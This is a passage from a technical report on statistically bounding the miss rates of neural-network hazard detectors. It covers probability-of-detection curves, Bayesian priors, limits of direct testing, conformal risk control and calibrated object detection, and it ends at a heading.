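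The difference grows as the target shrinks, because Hoeffding's sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerance. The one-sided version would need 37 million encounters instead of 15,000 to support a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴ after a test without misses. The inequality is useful when each result is a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a pedestrian that a predicted box covers, but there is little reason to use it for counts of hits and misses.

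### Bounding a whole detection function

A single miss rate averages over near and far hazards, but a planner choosing a safe speed needs the whole detection function. Industrial flaw inspectors have a long-established method for measuring such a function. They look for cracks with ultrasound, electric currents or cameras, and describe their performance with a probability-of-detection (POD) curve over crack size. According to *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (2017), these curves help demonstrate to regulators that an inspection process works, for example on the steam generator tubes of nuclear power plants.

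The data come from trials on samples with known flaws. Some analyses use signal strength and count a flaw as detected when the signal exceeds a threshold. Others record only a hit or a miss for each flaw. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019), which compared human and machine inspectors, used hit-or-miss data because finding flaws in noisy welds depends on recognising patterns as well as on signal strength. The same reasoning applies to a neural network that detects people, so the hit-or-miss method is the natural choice here.

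The simplest way to build the curve is to divide the distances into bins and compute an exact bound for each. This assumes nothing about the curve's shape, but it needs many hazards. Showing 90% detection with 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent hazards per bin. If there are ten bins and the claim is that all of them meet the limit, each bin needs a δ of 0.005 instead of 0.05, because any of the ten bounds could be wrong. That raises the minimum to 51 hazards per bin, or 510 in total.

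A fitted curve uses the data more efficiently because neighbouring distances support each other. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) uses a logistic curve,

POD(a) = exp(β₀ + β₁h(a)) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁h(a))),

where a is the crack size and h(a) is a chosen transformation of it, such as its logarithm. The analysis has three steps:

1. Find the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable.
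2. Keep every other pair of values that explains the data almost as well. The paper keeps a pair if twice the drop in log-likelihood is at most 5.99, which gives a region with roughly 95% confidence in large samples.
3. Draw the curve for every pair in this region and take the lowest value at each size.

The result is a lower confidence curve, which lies below the true curve at every size if the region contains the true pair. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) instead uses a closely related probit curve with a pointwise bound, which has 95% confidence at each size separately. A pointwise bound suits a claim about one critical crack size, but a robot that relies on the whole curve needs a bound that holds at all distances simultaneously.

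Inspectors usually summarise the curve by two sizes. The fitted curve reaches 90% detection at a₉₀, and the lower confidence curve reaches it at a larger size, a₉₀/₉₅. For a camera that detects hazards at a distance, the lower curve gives the smaller value instead. If the log-odds of detection are 6 − 0.04d at a distance of d metres, the fitted curve falls to 90% at 95 m, and the lower curve falls to 90% at some shorter distance. A safety argument should use the shorter distance. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) reports a similar saying among inspectors, that what matters is "the largest flaw we might miss". The paper also set the false alarm rate of its three algorithms to the same 3% before comparing their curves, and comparisons of perception systems need equal false alarm rates too.

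*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) traces the 90% and 95% figures to aircraft practice in the 1970s and notes that their basis is arbitrary. Detecting 90% of hazards would be very poor performance for an emergency braking system, so perception engineers can use the same method but need a higher detection target.

Fitted curves can also overstate detection at close range, where misses are most dangerous. A logistic curve that rises as hazards get closer always approaches 100%, so it can suggest near-certain detection at 10 m even if the network overlooks 1 person in 200 at any distance because of unusual clothing. An exact bound for the nearest bin is a good check on this. Distance or size alone may also be insufficient to predict detection. In the weld images of *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, the size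 at which flaws became detectable ranged from 15 to 40 microns, largely because the welds varied in thickness.

At long distances, the usual problem is lack of data. *Measuring Reliability of Object Detection Algorithms for Automated Driving Perception Tasks* (Xu, Blanchet and colleagues, 2021) used 3,768 road images to estimate the probability of a collision from a car's speed and the distance its camera software reported. Almost 90% of the objects were within 50 m, and beyond that distance the estimates became highly unstable. The method also left out objects that the software missed entirely, because it included only labelled objects that it could match to a detection. The results therefore describe errors in distance and cannot serve as a detection function.

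### Adding prior belief

Unlike the exact bound, which uses only the test results, a Bayesian analysis also uses what the assessor believed before the test. The assessor expresses these beliefs as a prior distribution over the possible miss rates and updates it with the results to obtain a posterior distribution. The assessor can then say that the miss rate is below ε with 95% probability, a claim that many people mistakenly read into an ordinary confidence level.

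*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the lidar and radar sensors of cars. It assumes that dangerous perception errors, both misses and false alarms, occur at an unknown rate per hour. The prior on this rate is a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x errors in t hours, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters a + x and b + t, so the prior acts roughly like a errors in b hours of earlier testing.

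For a target of 10⁻⁷ errors per hour, Berk and colleagues use Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in the absence of prior information, with a = 0.5 and b close to 0. The sensor then needs 1.92 × 10⁷ hours without an error. With a = 1, it needs 3.0 × 10⁷ hours, the same as for the classical method. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but Jeffreys' prior shortens the test by more than a third. Berk and colleagues call it conservative because it assigns almost no probability, before the test, to the sensor meeting the target, but it is the more lenient of the two. When a test produces few errors or none, the choice of prior can decide whether a sensor passes.

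They argue for the Bayesian approach by considering results across an industry. Suppose 1,000 sensors undergo a significance test at the 5% level, and 200 of them meet the target. If half of the good sensors and 5% of the bad ones pass, the approved group contains 100 good sensors and 40 bad ones. Almost 30% of the approved sensors would then fall short of the target, despite the "95% confidence". Calculating this share requires an estimate of how many of the tested sensors meet the target.

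A full prior distribution, however, contains more detail than anyone can justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) address this with conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the developers have met their goal". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least support to the claim being assessed.

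Let g be the developers' goal, which is stricter than the claimed bound ε, and let θ be the prior confidence that the detector meets it. For a test without misses, the worst prior puts probability θ on a miss rate of exactly g and the rest just above ε. The posterior confidence in the bound is then

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives, for small rates,

n ≈ ln[(1 − θ)(1 − δ) / (θδ)] / (ε − g).

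For the sign detector, ε is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the developers aimed for 2 × 10⁻⁵, the test lengths for 95% confidence are:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,200 |
| 50% | 16,400 |
| 10% | 28,600 |
| Classical exact bound, no prior | 15,000 |

A strong prior shortens the test by nearly three quarters, but an assessor who is only 50% confident needs slightly more data than under the classical method. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for fatal crashes. Showing that an automated car is as safe as human drivers requires 275 million miles without a fatality under the classical method, 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer, and 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

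With this method, no amount of testing can support a bound stricter than g. The method is also very sensitive to failures. With 90% prior confidence and one fatality, supporting a bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the effect of a failure also depends on how much the records reveal about it. They bound the combined rate of misses and false alarms for a safety monitor. If no failures occur, it makes no difference whether the log distinguishes the two. But if the assessor has a lower limit only for the combined rate, one failure of a known type can reduce confidence in the bound to zero, and no amount of further failure-free driving restores it. The worst-case prior can give a good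 monitor almost no chance of failing in that way, so the failure must have come from a bad one. An assessor whose log records only that a failure occurred would calculate that a finite amount of extra driving is enough to restore confidence. Less informative data therefore lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is meant to be conservative. Separate lower limits for misses and false alarms prevent the drop to zero, but the assessor has to be able to justify them.

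The argument for using prior belief is that people already know something about a detector before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a co-author of the Zhao paper, argues that no company would develop a vehicle without extensive precautions, and that a realistic analysis should assess how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions provide. It also criticizes claims of great safety that rest on far too little evidence.

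But justifying the prior may take as much evidence as justifying the claim. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For an observer who starts from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a prior confidence of 90% requires eight successes in eight projects. For the sign detector, success means meeting the goal of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and showing this by testing takes about 150,000 miss-free encounters for each of the eight earlier detectors. Years of service records might supply these encounters, but a new company with a new type of network has no such records.

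Prior belief is most defensible when it comes from a documented record or from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by other means. A developer's general optimism is a poor basis for it. A report that gives a Bayesian bound should also give the classical one, so that readers can see how much of the claim comes from the test.

### Where direct testing runs out

The rule of three shows how quickly the necessary evidence grows as the target shrinks.

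| Target | Failure-free evidence for 95% confidence | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per sign | 15,000 encounters | 7,500 flights with two signs each |
| 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving non-stop for over 12 years |
| 10⁻⁷ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁷ hours | 100 vehicles operating non-stop for 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | 100 vehicles operating non-stop for 3,400 years |

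Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made this argument for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, so 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce a first failure.

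They also examined two possible solutions. One was to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the improvement seen as developers remove faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

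The other option is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, because testers can run years of inputs in minutes, but it helps little with a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second.

Testers can accelerate the testing of a perception system more than that of a flight controller, because a miss can occur only when a hazard is present. If a machine meets one hazard every 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour corresponds to 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Testers could then replace 30 million hours of driving with 300,000 encounters, provided that these resemble the ones in service. That is still a very large test, and it does not measure the false alarm rate during the hours without a hazard.

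Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior belief, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. It therefore has only an even chance of running for another t hours. Showing a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours would require 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing. They stress that better statistical models cannot help, because failure-free operation provides so little information.

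They also argue that such extreme targets are reasonable. At 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much weaker target for each would be hard to defend.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the argument to automated cars. They found that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before a car goes on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also gives the figures of 275 million miles and 12 years. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover that distance in under seven weeks. The obstacle is partly timing, because a fleet large enough to produce the evidence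 would already be exposing the public to the risk.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety level. Another part of the standard, however, acknowledges that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate this way.

These arguments apply to neural networks because they depend only on the number of independent trials, not on what is inside the system. The impossibility of proving a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ does not excuse a developer from testing to a moderate limit, such as 1 in 5,000 encounters, which a serious test programme can reach.

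### Errors that invalidate a bound

The calculations above assume that the tester finalizes the detector and the test plan before testing, sees every hazard, and uses the data only once. If any of these conditions is broken, the bound can look correct but be far too low.

Reusing test data is probably the most tempting mistake. If a team evaluates 20 versions of a detector on the same encounters and reports the best result, it selects partly for luck. The team can correct for this by dividing δ by 20, which raises the zero-miss test for the sign detector from 15,000 encounters to about 30,000. The correction works only if the team fixed all 20 versions before looking at any results. Once developers study the misses and retrain the network to avoid them, each new version depends on the test data in ways the correction doesn't cover, so the safe course is to collect new data for the final test.

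Hazards missing from the labels are harder to notice, because the test contains no trace of them. If the people who label the recordings overlook 1 hazard in 100, and the detector misses half of those, this adds 5 × 10⁻³ to the miss rate, even if the detector finds every labelled hazard. That is 25 times the limit for the sign detector. More data of the same kind would only make the false bound look more precise. People and detectors are likely to miss some of the same hazards, since a person in dark clothing at the edge of the light is hard for both to see. Labels proposed by another network are riskier still, because the two networks may share blind spots. Staged encounters avoid the problem, because the testers know where they put the hazards. In ordinary recordings, a different type of sensor can help find hazards that the labels lack. Statistical methods do not automatically correct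 for missing labels, and even Salako and Muhammad, who study imperfect records, leave uncertain labels out of their model.

Extending a test until the detector passes also weakens a bound. Suppose a tester plans to run 15,000 encounters and requires no misses. After one miss, the tester extends the test to 23,700 encounters, then to 31,500 after a second and 38,800 after a third. Each of these tests would be valid on its own. A detector with a miss rate exactly at the limit should pass only 5% of the time, but it has about an 11% chance of passing at one of the four stages. Repeating a failed test from scratch is worse, since five attempts would give that detector a 23% chance of passing. A tester who wants the option of extending the test can divide δ among the planned stages in advance.

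Berk and colleagues warn that choosing the stopping point during the test biases their Bayesian result too. Many Bayesians would disagree, because the reason for stopping does not appear in Bayes' theorem. A regulator who cares how often bad detectors gain approval should still require the tester to fix the plan beforehand.

Finally, a bound applies only to the detector that was tested. A new threshold, a retrained network or a different camera makes a different detector. It is therefore invalid to remove the cause of an observed miss and then count that encounter as a hit, however good the repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to the harm the new fault could do. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the system for a long time afterwards.

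Evidence from an earlier version can reduce the testing an update needs. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an updated car must drive if the previous version covered 69 million miles without a fatality, which was enough to support the safety claim for that version. If the assessor is certain that the update is at least as safe, the update needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the prior confidence in the design applied to the old version, and for the new one the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is at least as safe as the old. Companies that update their software every few weeks would have to show with near-certainty that each update does not make the car less safe, or else repeat most of the testing.

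## Choosing a detection threshold that carries a guarantee

The exact bound applies to a threshold that the tester fixed before the test. Developers usually choose the highest threshold that still catches enough hazards in a set of labelled data. If they report the miss rate from the same data, it tends to be too low.

Suppose a developer has 100 images, each with a hazard, and picks the highest threshold that misses at most two of them. That threshold equals the third-lowest score the detector gives these images. A new image of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 3 in 101 chance of scoring below the threshold. The observed miss rate is 2%, but the true rate averages 2.97% over repetitions of this procedure. If the threshold were chosen in advance, the observed rate would equal the true rate on average.

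Confidence bounds also lose their stated confidence when a developer picks the threshold after seeing the test results, as they do when a team reports the best of several detector versions. If a developer calculates separate 95% bounds for the thresholds that produce zero, one, two and three misses in a large test, the chance that at least one bound is too low is about 11%. The developer therefore can't pick the most attractive combination of misses and false alarms and still claim 95% confidence.

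The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of images and calculate the exact bound on another. Several methods need no second set because they choose the threshold with a strict rule that lets the calibration set support a guarantee.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that limits the average loss on future images. It has four steps:

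1. Define a loss between 0 and 1 for each image. It can be the share of the image's hazards that the detector misses, or simply 1 if the detector misses any hazard and 0 if it finds them all.
2. Check that the loss is monotone, which means that lowering the threshold never increases it. A lower threshold normally only adds detections, so a hazard that the detector has found stays found.
3. Calculate the average loss R over the n calibration images at each threshold.
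4. Use the highest threshold at which

n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The expected loss on the next image is then at most ε. The developer has to choose ε before looking at the calibration results.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case in which the developer can already see the next image and adds it to the n calibration images. The ideal threshold would be the highest one at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most ε. It depends on which images are in the collection but not on their order. Because the images are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the one that comes next. The expected loss of the next image at the ideal threshold therefore equals the average loss over the collection, which is at most ε.

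Since the developer cannot see the next image, the rule assigns it the worst possible loss, which is 1. The term 1/(n + 1) comes from this assumption. The assumption can only push the threshold below the ideal one, and because the loss is monotone, a lower threshold cannot increase it.

With 100 calibration images and ε = 0.02, the condition becomes (100R + 1)/101 ≤ 0.02, so the average loss R can be at most 0.0102. If each image counts as either a hit or a miss, the detector can miss at most one image. The threshold is then the second-lowest score, and the next image's score has a 2 in 101 (1.98%) chance of falling below it.

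This target requires at least 49 images. With 48, the correction of 1/49, or 0.0204, exceeds the target even if the detector misses nothing. The taxiing aircraft's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign requires at least 4,999 signs. These have to be separate signs, because successive images of one sign are not exchangeable with images of new ones.

With a large calibration set, the rule is only slightly more cautious than necessary. If the cases are independent and the losses vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is also at least ε − 2/(n + 1), so with 1,000 images and ε = 0.02 it lies between 1.8% and 2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for evaluation, and aimed to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14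 percentage points.

### What the loss counts

A detector can meet a guarantee on the average share of hazards missed per image and still miss a much larger share of all hazards. Suppose 90 images show one person each and 10 images show ten people each, and the detector misses one person in every crowded image. The average share missed per image is 1%, but the detector has missed 10 of the 190 people, or 5.3%, and at least one person in 10% of the images.

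An average miss rate can also hide large differences between images. In *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, Luo and Zhou (2025) applied conformal risk control to polyp images with a target miss rate of 10%. The detector found 90.0% of each polyp's pixels on average, as intended, but the standard deviation was 25.1 percentage points. The standard deviation would be zero if the detector missed exactly a tenth of every polyp, and 30 points if it missed one polyp in ten entirely and found the rest in full. The actual result is much closer to the second case, which is far more dangerous for a patient.

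Luo and Zhou reduced the standard deviation to 15.8 points by correcting the network's pixel probabilities, ranking pixels within each image and setting separate thresholds for groups of images. Each group then needs at least 49 calibration images of its own for a target of 2%, as would each type of weather if it had a separate threshold. For hazard detection, counting any missed hazard as a loss of 1 is usually safer, since detecting only half of a pedestrian is not a meaningful success.

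### Average guarantees and guarantees for one calibration set

Conformal risk control limits only the average miss rate over possible calibration sets, so the threshold chosen from one particular set can easily give a miss rate above ε. The table compares this guarantee with one that holds with 95% confidence for the set drawn. It assumes that images are independent, that each is either a hit or a miss, and that ε = 0.02.

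| Calibration images | Misses allowed by conformal risk control | True miss rate that 5% of its thresholds exceed | Misses allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | Too few images, even with no misses |
| 1,000 | 19 | 2.8% | 12 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 2.2% | 176 |

With conformal risk control, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 2% is 40% for 100 images and 49% for 10,000. More images make the excess smaller but not less likely, because the rule is designed to give an average miss rate of almost exactly 2%.

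Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, provide the stricter guarantee:

P(miss rate at the chosen threshold ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability refers to the draw of the calibration set. Their method calculates an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at every threshold. It then chooses the highest threshold for which the bound is below ε both there and at every lower threshold. For hits and misses, they recommend the exact binomial bound.

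This method also compares many thresholds on the same data, but monotonicity makes the comparison harmless. The method can choose a threshold above the point where the true miss rate is exactly ε only if the confidence bound at that point is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. That point does not depend on the data, so an ordinary bound for a fixed threshold is enough. This protection holds only if the calibration cases are independent and the developer sets ε and δ in advance and follows the rule strictly.

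The sign detector shows how much the two guarantees can differ. With 4,999 signs, conformal risk control can meet its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the highest threshold that misses none of them. But there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate at this threshold exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁴. The stricter method needs 14,978 signs for 95% confidence that it doesn't, the same number as a test of a fixed threshold.

An average guarantee can be adequate when the risk is spread over many independent calibrations. If a company installs fire alarms at 1,000 sites and calibrates each alarm on images from its own site, cautious thresholds at some sites will offset poor ones at others, at least in the company's overall miss rate. A car manufacturer that puts the same threshold in every vehicle has no such offset, so a safety claim about a particular detector needs the guarantee with a separate δ.

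### Learn then Test

Both methods depend on a monotone loss, but not every loss is monotone. Some systems match each real object to the nearest predicted box. If a lower threshold adds a box that is nearer but covers the object less well, the match can change and the loss can rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that conformal risk control can exceed its target by almost any amount when the loss is not monotone. They fix this by replacing the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee but makes the system very cautious if the original loss is far from monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) address the same problem.

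*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance, then calculates a p-value for each one under the hypothesis that its miss rate is above ε. When every outcome is either a hit or a miss, the p-value can be the probability of seeing so few misses if the rate were exactly ε. A threshold passes if its p-value is small enough after correcting for the number of tests.

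The simplest correction is again to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.05, each p-value must be at most 0.0005. For ε = 0.02, the smallest test that a candidate can pass, with no misses, grows from 149 images to 377. The developer can use fewer images by testing the candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that fails, which needs no correction. For a miss rate, the natural order runs from the lowest threshold to the highest. The developer must choose the order without looking at the calibration data.

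With confidence 1 − δ, every threshold that passes meets the target. The developer can therefore use the same data to choose the passing threshold with the fewest false alarms. Choosing a threshold this way would invalidate ordinary bounds. The method can also select several settings together, such as a threshold and the number of images in which the detector must find a sign, and it can limit misses and false alarms at the same time. If no setting passes, it returns none, which is more useful to a safety engineer than a threshold without a guarantee.

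### Calibrating a complete object detector

An object detector also has to locate and classify each object. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate three settings: the threshold, a margin that enlarges every box, and a rule for listing the possible classes. The margin must be calibrated for the boxes that pass the threshold, yet the method uses the same calibration images to set both.

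To preserve the guarantee, the method calculates two thresholds. One assumes that the next image has the worst possible loss and the other assumes a loss of zero, so the ideal threshold lies between them. The method uses each threshold where it is the more cautious choice. In operation, the system uses the lower one, which keeps more boxes. The method sets the margins using the higher one, which keeps fewer boxes and so tends to require larger margins.

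Andéol and colleagues used 5,000 everyday photographs from the standard MS COCO collection, half for calibration and half for testing. They applied the method to two public networks, DETR and YOLOv8. The first step limits how often the system keeps too few boxes. One version of the loss is 1 when an image has fewer boxes than real objects, and the other is the shortfall as a fraction of the real objects.

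| Network | Loss | Target | Achieved | Boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | Any shortfall | 2% | 1.9% | 26.4 |
| DETR | Missing share | 2% | 1.8% | 18.9 |
| DETR | Any shortfall | 3% | 2.7% | 24.0 |
| DETR | Missing share | 3% | 2.6% | 14.4 |
| YOLOv8 | Any shortfall | 3% | 2.2% | 15.4 |
| YOLOv8 | Missing share | 3% | 3.1% | 10.1 |

One result is slightly above its target, which is consistent with a guarantee that holds only on average. The photographs were also the networks' validation images, so they may have influenced the networks' development. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that this could violate the method's assumptions.

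The loss counts boxes without checking where they are, so these figures are not miss rates. If an image shows one pedestrian and the system draws a single box around a litter bin, the loss is 0. Location matters only in the next step, which enlarges the boxes. One version of the loss in that step is the share of objects that their matched boxes still do not fully cover. With a target of 5%, DETR left 4.9% of objects uncovered, and its boxes grew to 1.6 times their original width and height on average. With a target of 10%, YOLOv8 left 9.6% uncovered, but its boxes grew to 3.9 times their original size, so large that a vehicle could hardly plan a path around them.

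The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms, because they do not increase the loss. In one photograph the system drew an extra box around two zebras it had already found separately, and in another it mislabeled the moon as a kite.

Even so, this guarantee covers more than some earlier ones. Andéol and colleagues point out that previous work applied conformal prediction only to boxes that matched a real object. Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians and its enlarged boxes fully cover 57 of them. The developer can truthfully report 95% coverage of detected pedestrians, although 43 of the 100 are not fully covered, including 40 with no box at all. Such a guarantee helps in judging the accuracy of reported positions, but it does not measure misses. It therefore helps to check whether the denominator is all real hazards or only those the detector found.

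### The price in false alarms

Sandireddy's November 2026 study of fire and smoke alarms shows a downside of calibrated thresholds. It uses the simplest form of the method, in which each image with fire or smoke is either a hit or a miss. The method sorts these images' scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score in position k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This step needs only images with fire or smoke, so it does not control the false alarm rate.

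For a miss rate of 5%, the median threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s when the highest-scoring box determined the image score. The common default of 0.5 would have been too high for both. The average miss rate met the target for every combination of network, scoring rule and target, but the false alarm rates differed widely:

| Scoring rule and network | Target 10% | Target 5% | Target 1% |
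|---|---|---|---|
| Highest box, YOLOv8n | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Highest box, YOLOv5s | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Three strongest boxes combined, YOLOv8n | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| Three strongest boxes combined, YOLOv5s | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Highest box, ignoring very small boxes, YOLOv8n | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| Highest box, ignoring very small boxes, YOLOv5s | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Reducing the target from 5% to 1% at least quadrupled false alarms. If a camera checked one image a minute and its scenes resembled those in the dataset, YOLOv8n with the highest-box rule would raise about 33 false alarms a day at the 5% target and 132 at the 1% target. The dataset includes many scenes that resemble fire or smoke, so an ordinary site might have fewer false alarms. Still, an operator would soon ignore an alarm that sounded every ten minutes or so.

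Ignoring very small boxes may remove noise, but it at least doubled the false alarm rate at the strictest target. Some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke. Once the rule discards their boxes, the threshold has to fall almost to zero to catch these images.

Doubtful labels also lead to more false alarms, because they force the threshold lower. One of the misses was a white plume from a power station's cooling towers, which the dataset labels as smoke. With 1,000 calibration images and a 1% target, conformal risk control allows nine misses. If five images have labels like this and the detector correctly does not flag them, only four misses remain for real fires, and the threshold has to be lower. Developers should therefore check the lowest-scoring calibration images by hand, using a labelling rule they set beforehand. If they remove difficult images because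 the detector missed them, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Hazards that no threshold can recover

When the network proposes no box for a hazard, as happened with some of the fire and smoke images, the hazard is missed at every threshold. The miss rate therefore cannot fall below the share of hazards without a box.

If 3 of 1,000 calibration images have no box, the strictest target that conformal risk control can meet with a useful threshold is 4/1,001, or about 0.4%. Any stricter target requires the alarm to sound for every image, which preserves the guarantee but makes the alarm useless.

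An object detector does not have this option, because it cannot draw a box around a hazard it has not located. The guarantee can then fail, because conformal risk control assumes that the lowest threshold keeps the loss within ε on every image. The location guarantee of Andéol and colleagues similarly assumes that the network proposes at least one box in each image, or at least as many boxes as there are objects if each box may match only one.

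Processing before the threshold can also raise the lowest miss rate that any threshold can achieve. Most detectors delete boxes that overlap strongly with a higher-scoring one so that they don't report the same object twice. This can remove the only box around a person standing partly behind someone else.

Before calibrating, developers can measure the floor by running the detector at its lowest threshold and counting the hazards that have no suitable box. If the cases are independent, an exact bound based on this count shows whether the target is plausible. If the floor is above ε, calibration cannot meet the target, and the developers need a better network, sharper images or another sensor.

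### Training the network for the guarantee

If the network does give every hazard a score, training can reduce the false alarms that come with the guarantee. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) first calibrated an existing network for polyp images in the usual way. To miss at most 1% of polyp pixels on average, the network had to mark as much as 80% of the healthy pixels as polyp. Additional training with a standard objective did not solve the problem.

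Their method calibrates the threshold during training. It splits each small batch of training images in half, using the first half to set the threshold that meets the miss target and the second to measure the false alarms at that threshold. It then adjusts the network to reduce those false alarms, taking into account that the threshold will move when the network changes.

This works because the threshold equals the score of a single borderline pixel. If the network learns to give such pixels higher scores, the threshold can rise and many false alarms disappear. Standard training gives these pixels no special weight. After training, the developer sets the final threshold on fresh calibration images, because the network has adapted to the training images, which are therefore no longer exchangeable with new ones.

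Yeh and colleagues tested the method at targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, with ten random divisions of the data. It reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the target, while the miss rate stayed within its limit. The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets, so a claim about one detector would need a stricter rule for the final threshold.

The saving may also be smaller for detectors of whole hazards. A polyp network scores every pixel, so there is always a score for training to raise. If an object detector proposes no box for a pedestrian, there is no score to adjust, and the training objective would have to reward the network for proposing one.

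## From single images to whole encounters

The per-image limit of 0.1 for the taxiing aircraft's sign detector relies on the assumption that misses are independent, which *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* acknowledges is unrealistic. The 12 images of a sign arrive a tenth of a second apart, and the network processes each one without using the earlier ones. When two images are nearly identical, the network will usually make the same mistake in both.

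### Why misses come in runs

Some causes of a miss change from one image to the next, while others last for the whole encounter. Salay and colleagues discuss a car that is about to turn left and miscalculates the speed of an oncoming vehicle because its detector repeatedly gets that vehicle's position wrong. The errors may be independent from image to image if rain causes them, but they recur in every image if the cause is the oncoming vehicle's surface.

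Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show a typical case from lidar recordings made in Karlsruhe. A detector misses a car in three successive scans, probably because the car is far away and its black paint absorbs the laser light, and then finds it again. If the tracking software assumes independent misses with a probability of 5% each, three misses reduce its confidence that the car still exists from 99.9% to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", which tends to persist from scan to scan. The confidence then falls only to 87.5%. This helps the software keep tracking a car it has already detected, but it doesn't help with a hazard that the detector has never found.

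Even short runs of misses can be dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined what happens when the car ahead temporarily disappears from a vehicle's perception. On a highway, gaps of more than 0.4 seconds (four images at ten images a second) led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing car as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

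Engineers can account for part of the link between misses by estimating separate miss rates for known conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates a rate for each driving scenario because, for example, a stationary object may be harder to detect than a moving one. But signs in the same scenario still differ, and a faded sign stays faded throughout the approach, so misses of that sign remain linked.

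### One undetectable sign in a hundred

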